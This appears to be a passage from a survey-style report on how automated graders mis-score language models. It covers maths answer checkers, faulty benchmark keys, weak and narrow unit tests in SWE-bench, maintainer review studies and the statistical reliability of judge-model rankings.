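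Simple punctuation caused many of the failures. Both Math-Verify settings accepted ½ written in LaTeX but rejected it when a full stop followed. Xin attributes 93.0% of the LaTeX setting's failures to spaces and punctuation. That share is high partly because half of the rewrites changed spaces or punctuation, but the LaTeX setting also rejected 37% of those rewrites and only about 3% of the others. The plain-expression setting rejected 50% and 38%, so its problems went well beyond spaces and punctuation.

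Models do not produce these rewrites in equal proportions, so the figures do not measure how many marks a model would lose. Huang and colleagues tested three popular checkers on real responses to problems from four maths datasets. They treated GPT-4o's verdicts as correct, after finding that they agreed with human verdicts on 1,000 examples (kappa 0.93). For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a strong reasoning model of early 2025, more than 99% of the answers that the checkers accepted were correct. But the checkers accepted, on average, only 86% of the correct answers, and only 78% on the hardest dataset. On general science questions, Math-Verify accepted 47% of the correct answers.

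The checkers rejected a larger share of correct answers from strong reasoning models than from weaker ones, which can change how the models rank. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to difficult problems that only the stronger models solve and whose answers take more complicated forms.

Other measurements vary with the checker and the problems. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a test on 500 MATH problems in which a rule-based checker wrongly rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. The survey also cites *TinyV* (2025), which found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. For one source of problems the share was over half. Because these are shares of rejected responses, they depend on how often the model was wrong as well as on the checker, and are not comparable with the 10.4%. *TinyV* counted a response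 as correct when two language models agreed that it was, so errors common to both could affect the result. The most frequent causes of wrong rejections were differences in language, formatting and notation.

Huang and colleagues improved the results by sending every answer the rules rejected, along with the answer key, to a small model. This raised sensitivity by about 3 points, and more than 98% of the accepted answers were still correct. The classifier fallback that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested helped less, but it ran only when extraction failed. However, Huang and colleagues also found that empty characters or garbled text, which a rule would reject, could fool models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

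### Regrading the Open LLM Leaderboard

In February 2025, Hugging Face replaced the leaderboard's old maths checker with Math-Verify and re-evaluated all 3,751 models. The maths test consisted of 1,324 problems from the hardest level of MATH. On average, a model's score rose by 61 problems, or 4.66 percentage points.

The gains varied widely between models. Qwen models' scores more than doubled, and DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled. DeepSeek models usually put the final answer in a LaTeX box, which the old extraction rule did not recognize. Some models gained nearly 90 points on the algebra subsets, where answers are often sets or matrices. Nvidia's AceMath models moved to the top of the maths ranking, with Qwen derivatives just below them. In the overall ranking, which combined mathematics with other tests, the top four places stayed the same, but many models rose by 200 places or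 more.

Hugging Face did not compare the new ranking with human grading. Xin's audit later showed that Math-Verify also makes mistakes, so some of the new positions may be wrong too. The new ranking is still almost certainly an improvement, because the old checker recorded no answer for responses that clearly contained one. The old scores partly measured whether a model copied the format of the five examples in its instructions, while people consulting a maths ranking wanted to compare mathematical ability.

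### Omni-MATH and its two graders

A grading model can avoid many of these failures, as the earlier comparisons of reference matching showed, but it has to be good enough for the answers it grades. Omni-MATH (listed as OmniMath in the earlier table) has 4,428 Olympiad-level problems and came with a grading model, Omni-Judge, which does reference matching despite its name.

Omni-Judge is built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. *Omni-MATH* (2024) tested it on answers from eight models, treating GPT-4o's verdicts as correct, and reports that both graders ranked the models in the same order. Omni-Judge had been trained on answers from five of the eight, which made the test easier, but the results for the other three were similar.

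In *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) audited both the problems and the grader. A mathematician read every problem statement twice. The team edited 647 of them (14.6%) and tagged 247 (5.6%) as unsuitable for comparison with an exact answer. The tagged problems include 115 that ask for a proof, 61 that depend on an image and 54 that ask for an estimate, with some overlap.

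These items penalised reasonable answers. GPT-5 replied to 28 of the image problems that it lacked the information to solve them, and the auditors confirmed that the information was missing. Omni-Judge marked 27 of these replies wrong, and a second matcher, GPT-5 mini, marked all 28 wrong. On an estimation problem with a true answer of 130,348, GPT-5 scored zero for an estimate of 143,498, which would have earned 18.44 of 25 points under the contest's own formula. Another faulty item may have rewarded memorised data. It asks for the smallest positive integer that appears in no problem at a particular contest, which nobody could work out without the contest papers, yet GPT-5 gave the answer in the key, 22.

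Ballon and colleagues then had both matchers grade five models on the 4,181 problems without tags:

| Model | Score with Omni-Judge | Score with GPT-5 mini | Omni-Judge minus GPT-5 mini, hardest quarter of problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% | +3.9 |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% | +2.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% | −12.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% | −9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% | −6.7 |

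Gemini 3 Pro moves from third place to first, and Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0.6. GPT-5 mini's grading raised GPT-5's score by only 1 point and Gemini 3 Pro's by 6.5 points, so bias towards its own model family does not seem to explain the difference.

The two matchers, GPT-5 mini and Omni-Judge, disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, or 8.1%. GPT-5's two scores differ by only 1 point, or about 44 answers, because most of these disagreements cancelled out. GPT-5 mini must have accepted roughly 191 answers that Omni-Judge rejected, and rejected roughly 147 that Omni-Judge accepted.

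Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 disagreements between the two matchers. In 14, the benchmark item was at fault: 11 had wrong or incomplete answer keys, and three had badly posed problems. In another 84, one matcher was clearly wrong, and in 81 of those (96.4%) it was Omni-Judge. That percentage applies only to the disagreements. If the sample is typical, Omni-Judge misgraded about 6.5% of all GPT-5's answers, plus any that both matchers got wrong.

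Most of its mistakes were failures to recognise equivalent expressions. In one case the key was 1/2 + √93/6 and GPT-5 had written (3 + √93)/6. In a harder case, GPT-5 had correctly reduced a sum over n terms to n(n + 1)/3, rounded up. Qwen3-1.7B had agreed almost perfectly with MATH-Verify in Chandak and colleagues' experiment, but those problems have simpler answers. A matcher that is adequate for one benchmark can fail on a harder one, or on the same one as the tested models improve.

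The mathematicians did not annotate the other four models' answers, so the cause of Gemini 3 Pro's large loss is uncertain. Response length may have contributed, because Ballon and colleagues ran Omni-Judge with a limit of 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words), including its instructions, and long responses may not have fitted.

Improving the matcher does not fix errors in the answer key. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers (m, n) for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists only (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). GPT-5 gave an infinite family that also includes (9, 2), which satisfies the condition because 17 divides 85. GPT-5 mini rejected the answer because it was instructed to treat the key as correct. Omni-Judge accepted it, but only because it failed to detect that the answer differed from the key. Ballon and colleagues did not check the keys systematically, so more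 such errors probably remain in the corrected benchmark.

### Finding faulty items from the pattern of answers

Checking thousands of keys by hand is expensive, so Truong and colleagues used the models' results to decide which items experts should inspect first. A benchmark that reports one average treats all its items as measures of a single ability. If that is right, a more able model has a better chance on every item, and success on one item should go with success on the others. For items j and k:

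covariance(result on j, result on k) = covariance(p_j(θ), p_k(θ)) ≥ 0

Here p_j(θ) is the chance that a model of ability θ gets item j right. The equation assumes that a model's results on different items are independent once its ability is fixed. The covariance cannot be negative because both chances rise with ability. A wrong key in a multiple-choice item can make p_j fall as ability rises, which produces the negative discrimination worked out earlier.

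The team used three statistics to find such items. Item-total correlation is the same as item discrimination, except that the total includes the item. The scalability coefficient compares an item's covariances with the variation expected by chance. The tetrachoric correlation assumes that each right-or-wrong result on two items comes from applying a cut-off to a continuous scale, and estimates the correlation between the two scales. Suppose 10 of 80 models get both a suspect item and another item right, 10 get only the suspect item right, 50 get only the other one right, and 10 get neither. The correlation is negative because the product of the "both" and "neither" counts (10 × 10) is smaller than the product of the two "only" counts (10 × 50).

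The data came from HELM and covered between 40 and 91 models on each of nine benchmarks, including GSM8K, medical and Thai exams, several parts of MMLU, and the safety benchmark AIR-Bench. For each benchmark, experts reviewed the 50 items with the most suspicious tetrachoric correlations. The published precision of 84% comes from the benchmark with the most flawed items among those reviewed, 42 of 50, and precision was lower on the others.

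Precision also depends on how common faults are in the benchmark. When people checked the first 100 GSM8K questions, without using the statistics to select them, they found about 30 invalid. According to Stanford AI Lab's summary of the study, 93.3% of the faults were grading issues (about 28 questions), 3.3% were ambiguous questions (about one) and 3.3% were wrong keys (about one). In this sample, the fixed rule for reading answers caused far more faults than mistakes in writing the questions and keys.

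The experts found other kinds of fault elsewhere:

- In the Thai exam, scanning software had misread the Thai numeral seven as three, so the correct option was missing from a question about the number of nouns in a passage.
- Some MMLU questions had lost their correct option when someone cut five choices down to four. Others referred to a photograph or an earlier question that was not there.
- One medical key stated that blood lactate falls during intense exercise, when in fact it rises.
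- An AIR-Bench prompt used "bird" as slang for a woman, and models that wrote a story about an actual bird did better.

The method flagged some sound items and missed some faulty ones. On GSM8K, the three statistics found different faults, and none found them all. The method also needs many varied models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 from at least ten organisations, which a new benchmark will rarely have. They also suggest using a language model for a first review. On the same 100 GSM8K questions, 98% of the items that OpenAI's o1 called invalid were invalid, so a model can help find errors made by a fixed rule.

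Truong and colleagues did not re-rank the models after their own review, but they cite an earlier revision of GSM8K by Joshua Vendrow and colleagues. DeepSeek-R1 was third from last among the models compared before that revision and second after it. Such a large change is possible because leading models answer nearly all GSM8K questions correctly, so only a few questions separate them. If many of those are faulty, the ranking is a poor measure of mathematical ability. The same number of faulty questions would matter much less between models 20 points apart.

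### Humanity's Last Exam and proved answer keys

Wrong keys are harder to find when few people can answer the questions, as in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. OpenAI's o3-mini model grades the responses by matching them to the keys. Ballon and colleagues adapted the exam's grading instructions for GPT-5 mini, so the rejected answer about pairs of integers shows what can happen in this exam when a key is incomplete.

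FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI systems for science, examined the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions in 2025. It estimated that about 29% had answers that conflicted with published research. Some of those answers may still be right, since published papers can be mistaken. But if all of them were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 71%, and it could score higher only by giving some of the same wrong answers. The exam's makers released a refined version, HLE-Diamond, in 2026.

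In mathematics, a stricter remedy is to keep only answers that a computer can prove. *RePro* (2026) describes a method that rewrites benchmark problems and translates them into Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a proof. An automated prover then tries to prove each answer, and if it fails, the method discards and regenerates the item. The final answer must appear in the proof exactly as the problem asks for it, so that no further calculation or simplification is needed.

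A valid proof guarantees the answer to the Lean version of the problem, but not that this version means the same as the wording given to the tested models. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks that reported 4,833 possible faults, 398 of them proved mechanically. The faults included statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove. Keeping only items that an automated prover can handle may also remove some of the hardest problems, which are the most needed to separate the best models.

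## Unit tests and maintainers' verdicts on code

A computer can check code by running it, which gives code the same advantage as mathematics. But the tests in SWE-bench Verified, the best-known coding benchmark, reject some correct solutions and accept some wrong ones. The software's maintainers reviewed AI-written changes that had passed these tests and would have rejected about half, even after an adjustment for their own inconsistency.

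### How SWE-bench Verified scores a change

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem began as an issue, which is a bug report or feature request. A developer resolved it with a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers merged into the code. The tested model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch, or set of edits.

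The grader applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the model never sees. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and must pass on the new code, which indicates that the patch resolved the issue. Tests in the second set pass on the old code and must still pass on the new code, which indicates that the patch broke nothing else. A patch gets no credit if it fails any test in either set.

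The tests come from the project itself, and the developer who made the original fix usually added the ones that check it. Developers write such tests to verify one particular patch, but the benchmark uses them to distinguish all possible correct patches from all possible wrong ones (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026, *SWE-ABS*).

Unit test results are very repeatable, though not perfectly so. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified*, which reports the research group's own runs of the benchmark, leaves out 16 of the 500 problems because they do not run reliably on the group's machines. For example, some of their tests need network access.

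### Narrow tests and weak tests

A narrow test rejects correct solutions because it checks a detail the issue doesn't mention. One problem is to make pylint, a program that analyses Python code, show the types that programmers have declared in its diagrams. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. A patch that meets every requirement in the issue but names the function differently fails with an import error.

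Tests can also reject correct solutions by checking for more than the problem description asks. In a problem from the algebra program SymPy, the pull request fixed three issues, but the benchmark's description gives only one of them. Models often fixed that one and failed the tests for the other two. OpenAI calls these "wide" tests.

A weak test accepts wrong solutions. One issue in Django, a toolkit for building websites, asked for a new way of passing a database password to another program. The receiving code accepts only text, so the original fix converts the password to text first. The test used only a password that was already text, so 25 AI patches without the conversion passed.

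To find more such gaps, Yu and colleagues had language models write extra tests, along with plausible but faulty patches that showed where the tests were still too weak. They strengthened the tests for about half of the 500 problems, then regraded 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, from the 30 highest-ranked coding agents. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%). The agent TRAE fell from first place to fifth as its score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%.

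These figures allow a rough estimate of specificity if the stronger tests are right and the original tests rejected no correct patches. Under those assumptions, TRAE had wrong patches for 37.8% of the problems, and the original tests caught 56% of those patches. The original tests caught 65% of the wrong patches from live-SWE-agent, which moved from second place to first, and unequal error rates like these can reverse a ranking.

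Some of the 2,184 rejected patches may still be correct, because language models wrote the new tests and a vote among three models decided which of the deliberately altered patches were actually faulty. The Django example is debatable too. The issue, as the paper summarises it, doesn't mention non-text passwords, so a test for them checks something the model has to infer. Engineers might disagree about whether that is a reasonable expectation or a wide test.

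An earlier attempt found far fewer errors. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests, corrected the program that reads the test results, and identified 169 wrongly accepted patches on SWE-bench Verified. Even these corrections changed 11 of 45 leaderboard positions. Amazon's agent, which had led by 0.8 points, ended up tied for first.

### OpenAI's audits

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faulty problems from an older benchmark, SWE-bench. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flaws in the benchmark.

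The audit covered the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). About 49 had narrow tests, 26 had wide tests and seven had other faults.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because problems with unfair tests are more likely to be ones that a model keeps failing. The 82 problems are 16.4% of the 500, and this is a minimum, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Epoch AI had earlier been confident that only 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed. A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. The audit was also poorly suited to finding weak tests, because they make problems easier to pass.

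OpenAI's other reason for abandoning the benchmark was contamination, meaning that a model's training data included the problems or their solutions. Even perfect tests would not prevent this, because it is not a grading error. Given part of one issue's title, GPT-5.2 reproduced the original fix exactly. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash also recalled details of problems or fixes word for word.

The two faults interact, because a narrow test is more likely to accept a correct patch from a model that remembers the original fix than from one that solves the problem independently. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning referred to Django adding a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

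OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark also built from project histories. It withdrew that recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a review with five engineers per task found 249. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

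The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had already reached 80.3%. If all the broken tasks had been impossible, the score could not have exceeded about 70%. Models must therefore have passed some of these tasks, either by submitting incomplete fixes that weak tests accepted or by guessing or remembering the unstated requirements.

As of September 2026, Epoch AI labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" but still publishes results for the 484 problems it can run. Epoch's scores from before and after February 2026 are not comparable, because an upgrade to the software around the models raised scores considerably. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail that includes the hidden requirements in its tests and a second score on any cleaner subset of problems.

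### What maintainers would merge

A patch can pass sound tests and still be code no project would want. METR (2026) asked four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in the benchmark, to review 296 AI patches for 95 of the benchmark's problems. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch or ask for changes, without being told who or what had written it.

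METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction for a grader with sensitivity of 0.68 and perfect specificity.

After this adjustment, the models' scores from maintainers averaged 24 points lower than their scores from the tests. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the average gap was 35 points.

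The adjustment is uncertain because it depends on only 47 patches. The true acceptance rate for such patches could plausibly be from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted rate for the model with 34% acceptance between 43% and 63%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The method also assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good AI patch as a good human one. But some may have recognised the human patches, which were already part of their projects, or guessed from the style that a patch was AI-written.

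Reviewers treat code differently when they know an AI wrote it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of code reviewers, asked how willing they would be to accept a change without further explanation once it had passed the automated checks. They were less willing if an AI had written the change, for all eight types of change in the survey. For refactoring, which reorganises code without changing its behaviour, 146 respondents rated the AI version lower and 21 rated it higher.

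METR grouped the maintainers' objections into failures of core functionality, damage to other code, and poor code quality, such as wordy code or ignoring the project's conventions. If a patch passed the tests but doesn't fix the issue or breaks something else, the tests were too weak. If it works but is badly written, the test result was correct, and the maintainer was applying a broader standard than the tests can measure. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models.

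The order of the models changed too. METR estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time:

| Model | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
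| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

GPT-5 drops from second place to joint last, and Kendall's tau between the columns is only 0.3. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths. Each model had between 30 and 63 passing patches, so the order in the right-hand column could easily change if the study were repeated. The large difference between the columns is much more reliable.

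METR doesn't take the result as proof that the models couldn't write mergeable code. The models had one attempt each, while human developers usually revise their work after a review, and better instructions might have fixed many of the problems.

### Disagreement between reviewers

METR's study doesn't directly measure how often two maintainers agree, because each patch had one reviewer. The closest substitute is the 68% acceptance rate, which compares a maintainer's verdict in the study with the project's original decision. Some of the disagreement may have arisen because the issues were old and the maintainers could not run the usual automated checks.

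Most of the disagreement over the human patches seems to concern finishing touches. On average, the maintainers rated these patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable, and they rated about 85% of them at 80% or more. METR therefore tried counting any patch rated at 80% or more as a success. The models' adjusted scores were still only about half as high as their test scores, so objections to minor details do not explain the gap.

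Dividing a score by 0.68 multiplies its variance by about 2.2, so evaluators can offset random disagreement by using roughly twice as many patches. More patches would not reveal a bug that the tests never check for, or correct for a maintainer who is consistently strict. The adjusted gap between tests and maintainers was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one reviewer, so evaluators can't tell from these data whether the gaps for those projects reflect strict maintainers or weak tests.

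If the same person reviews every model's patches for a given problem, that person's general strictness affects the ranking less than a dislike of one model's style would. Finding out whether such a dislike is widely shared would require more maintainers per project.

METR's results are also in some tension with OpenAI's audit. METR counted patches that failed the tests as failures, after maintainers looked at 31 such patches for 27 problems and found only one problem (3.7%) where the tests had rejected a valid patch. However, a sample of this size is compatible with a rate as high as 19%, and METR did not choose the patches at random. The two organisations also asked different questions, since OpenAI's engineers looked for tests that could reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged particular patches, many of which may have had other faults.

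### FrontierCode

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, tries to assess patches as broadly as a maintainer would without needing a new review for each one. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects and turned their standards into a list of criteria, spending more than 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are blockers, which a patch must meet before a maintainer would merge it. The others cover matters such as readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch gets a weighted total of the criteria it satisfies.

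The grading combines programs and models:

- Ordinary tests check behaviour, and the project's own tools check that the code builds and follows formatting rules.
- The grader runs the tests that the agent wrote on the original, faulty code, where they have to fail. If they pass, they don't detect the problem.
- Limits on the files and the number of lines changed catch patches that alter more than they need to. A model judges some finer questions of scope.
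- Where many solutions are valid, a model adapts the tests to the names and wording in the patch before they run. This would help with problems like pylint's `get_annotation`.
- A model reads the patch and scores qualities such as design and style against written instructions.

Each task's author looks for weak criteria by trying to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution. The author also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference to see whether the criteria wrongly reject it.

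One task requires a new function, `LOG_WARNING`, to print every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output is identical, but a later change to `LOG_WARNING` would affect only the first line. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the patch scores zero. The patch would have passed ordinary tests, and another maintainer might have accepted it.

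Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) keeps most of this method but has 43% more blockers and draws its tasks from 55% more projects. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness, such as whether an agent that fixes a bug in one place also fixes it elsewhere. Extra criteria catch more bad patches, but each can also reject good patches. If each blocker independently failed 2% of good patches, ten blockers would reject 18% of them, and 43% more blockers would reject 25%.

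The new version spreads the models' scores more widely. The eight models that Cognition compared scored from 43.9% to 54.6% on version 1.1 and from 17.7% to 45.5% on version 2.0. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra kept the top two places, while SWE-2 fell from third to sixth. Because the tasks changed along with the criteria, these results don't show how much of the difference comes from the grading.

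Evidence that FrontierCode's verdicts match those of maintainers is mostly indirect. Maintainers wrote the criteria, and Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over other benchmarks from an analysis of agents' attempts. They describe this improvement in two different ways, first as a lower rate of false positives than SWE-Bench Pro's and elsewhere as fewer misclassifications of both kinds than other leading benchmarks. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels the benchmark "Not enough info". In a direct test, maintainers who did not write the criteria would review a sample of graded patches without seeing the scores. METR's 68% suggests that even a grader that perfectly copied one maintainer's judgement would often disagree with another maintainer.

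## Nine judges scoring chat benchmarks

Most requests to a chatbot have no answer key, and no program can test the reply, so chat benchmarks rely on judges. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured how much the rankings depend on the judge. When one judge marks each answer, disagreement between judges about particular models limits how reliable the ranking can be, however many questions are added. This limit depends heavily on the choice of judges and their instructions. It nearly disappears when the judge instead picks the better of two answers, but then the order of the answers affects the verdict.

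### How the study worked

Anand drew prompts at random from the chat benchmarks MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. MT-Bench, introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), has 80 two-turn questions on subjects such as writing, maths and coding. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts and AlpacaEval 2 has 805. Anand built a fourth set by screening 71 candidate prompts and keeping those on which the marks of five trial models differed most.

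Fourteen models each answered the prompts from the three public benchmarks under three prompt settings. Anand treats each combination of model and setting as a separate "system", for a total of 42. Nine judges each scored every answer three times for overall quality, from 0 to 5. Including the screened set, they made about 350,000 judgements.

Six of the judges were current models, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. The other three were a deliberately weak model, an older model of the kind published papers often used, and a second copy of one of the six, accessed through a different provider. The study has a single author, and other researchers have to ask for the data to check the results.

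### Why marks differ

Because every judge marked every answer, Anand could separate several sources of variation. The method comes from generalizability theory, a branch of educational testing, and divides the variance of the marks into components:

- **Model:** some models get higher marks than others, averaged over all items and judges. A ranking is supposed to reflect this component.
- **Item:** some items get higher marks than others, whichever model answers.
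- **Judge:** some judges are stricter than others.
- **Model-item:** a model does unusually well or badly on a particular item.
- **Model-by-judge:** a judge is unusually generous or harsh to a particular model across the whole benchmark.
- **Item-judge:** a judge is unusually strict on a particular item, whichever model answers.
- **Three-way:** a judge gives one model's answer to one item an unusually high or low mark.
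- **Residual:** a judge gives the same answer a different mark when run again.

If all models answer the same items and face the same judges, then hard items and strict judges lower every model's score equally and leave the ranking alone. The same is true of the item-judge component. The other four sources of variation can change the ranking, and they add up to the error variance of a model's average mark:

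error variance = model-item / I + model-by-judge / J + three-way / (I × J) + residual / (I × J × R)

Here I is the number of items, J the number of judges and R the number of times each judge marks each answer. Reliability is the share of the variation in average marks that comes from real differences between models:

reliability = model variance / (model variance + error variance)

The minimum detectable difference is the smallest gap between two models that the design can tell from noise:

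minimum detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2 × error variance)

The 2 accounts for the error in both models' averages. Two equally good models would show a gap at least this large only 5% of the time. The name is slightly misleading, since a true difference of exactly this size would cross the threshold in only half of all experiments. To be detected in four out of five experiments, a true difference must be about 1.4 times as large.

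### MT-Bench worked through

On MT-Bench, the model variance was 0.044, the model-item variance 0.286 and the three-way variance 0.267. Anand's other results imply a model-by-judge variance of about 0.029 and a residual of about 0.10. With 30 items and one judge marking once, the error variance is:

0.286/30 + 0.029 + 0.267/30 + 0.10/30 ≈ 0.051

The reliability is therefore 0.044 / (0.044 + 0.051) ≈ 0.46. The same calculation for other designs gives:

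| Items | Judges | Reliability | Minimum detectable difference (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| 80 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 300 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| 30 | 2 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 80 | 5 | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| 30 | Unlimited | 0.82 | 0.27 |

Using 300 items instead of 30 raises reliability from 0.46 to 0.58. Keeping the original 30 items but adding a second judge raises it to 0.59, with 60 gradings per model instead of 300. Anand finds that the most precise design for 120 gradings on MT-Bench has four judges each mark the same 30 items once.

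### The single-judge ceiling

With one judge and an unlimited number of items, every part of the error variance that contains I shrinks to zero. Only the model-by-judge variance remains:

ceiling = model variance / (model variance + model-by-judge variance) = 0.044 / (0.044 + 0.029) ≈ 0.60

Evaluators conventionally want a reliability of at least 0.8, which a single judge drawn from this panel could never reach on MT-Bench.

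Adding judges also has a limit when the number of items is fixed, despite Anand's summary that "Items saturate; judges do not". With 30 items, even an unlimited panel would reach a reliability of only 0.82. The study finds that MT-Bench needs 25 judges to reach 0.8 because that target is almost at the limit for 30 items. With all 80 MT-Bench questions, the same components imply that five judges would be enough.

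Messing used 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, three judges and five wordings of the judging instructions to simulate how confidence intervals that ignore this limit behave as the data grow. The standard 95% interval from one judge and one wording was reasonably accurate with 100 matches. With 2,000 matches, it contained the average result across all judges and wordings only 78% of the time.

### Whether a fixed rule avoids the ceiling

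The main statistical argument for rule-based scoring is that a program that always applies the same rule has no model-by-judge variance, three-way variance or residual. If such a program could grade MT-Bench, and the model and model-item variances stayed the same, reliability would be 0.82 with 30 items and 0.98 with 300.

Part of this advantage comes from how the calculation defines a repeat measurement. A benchmark that always used the same judge would also give nearly the same ranking on each new large sample of items. The ceiling appears because Anand asks whether a different judge would give the same ranking. If we also ask whether a different reasonable scoring rule would give the same ranking, we must include a model-by-rule variance, which extra items cannot reduce either. For example, when Hugging Face regraded its leaderboard, some models' maths scores rose far more than others'.

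*Same Answer, New Box* (2026) describes another rule that favours some models. One extraction program returns the whole response if it finds no boxed answer, and the scorer then reads only the first character. A response that begins with "Answer" therefore counts as option A. Across 33,000 multiple-choice outputs, this rule produced a correct mark for 7.0% of the responses from base models and 4.6% of those from the same models after further training, which made the training look less effective than it was.

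Prompt wording can have a similar effect. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, four versions of the prompt accounted for only 2.7% of the variance. A fifth version left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses ran past the length limit. If Messing had scored those responses as wrong instead of excluding that version, prompt wording would have accounted for 70% of the variance. Faults like these are easier to find and correct in a scoring rule than in a judge, because a person can read the rule.

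### How the choice of judges moves the ceiling

Anand's nine-judge panel included models that few evaluators would choose today. Removing the weak judge, the older judge and the duplicate raised the ceiling on all four sets of items:

| Set of items | Items marked | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed for 0.8 with 30 items, from the nine | From the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
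| MT-Bench | 42 | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 32 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Screened prompts | 30 | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 17 | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |

Three of the four sets can reach 0.8 with a single current judge, and MT-Bench falls just short. The Arena-Hard figures are the least certain because they come from only 17 items. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 normally use pairwise judging, so these results describe their prompts under a general marking scheme, not the benchmarks as people use them.

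The six current judges come from only two companies, so their figures may be optimistic. When Anand repeated the exercise with five open-weight judges, those from different model families disagreed with each other roughly 2.2 times as much as those from the same family. A wider range of good judges could therefore have a lower ceiling. Running the same judge through another provider made very little difference.

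Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, ran a separate experiment with MT-Bench's own instructions and 1–10 scale. Five models answered all 80 questions ten times each and also served as judges. Their published average marks imply a single-judge ceiling of about 0.57, or about 0.97 with only the three strongest judges (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6).

The 0.97 depends on which models compete. All three of those judges put Llama 3.3 70B fourth and Qwen 2.5 7B last, and this easy distinction accounts for most of the model variance. If only GPT-5.2, Gemini and Claude compete, the same calculation gives a ceiling below 0.1. Three models are too few for a precise estimate, but the judges clearly disagreed about these three more than the models differed on average.

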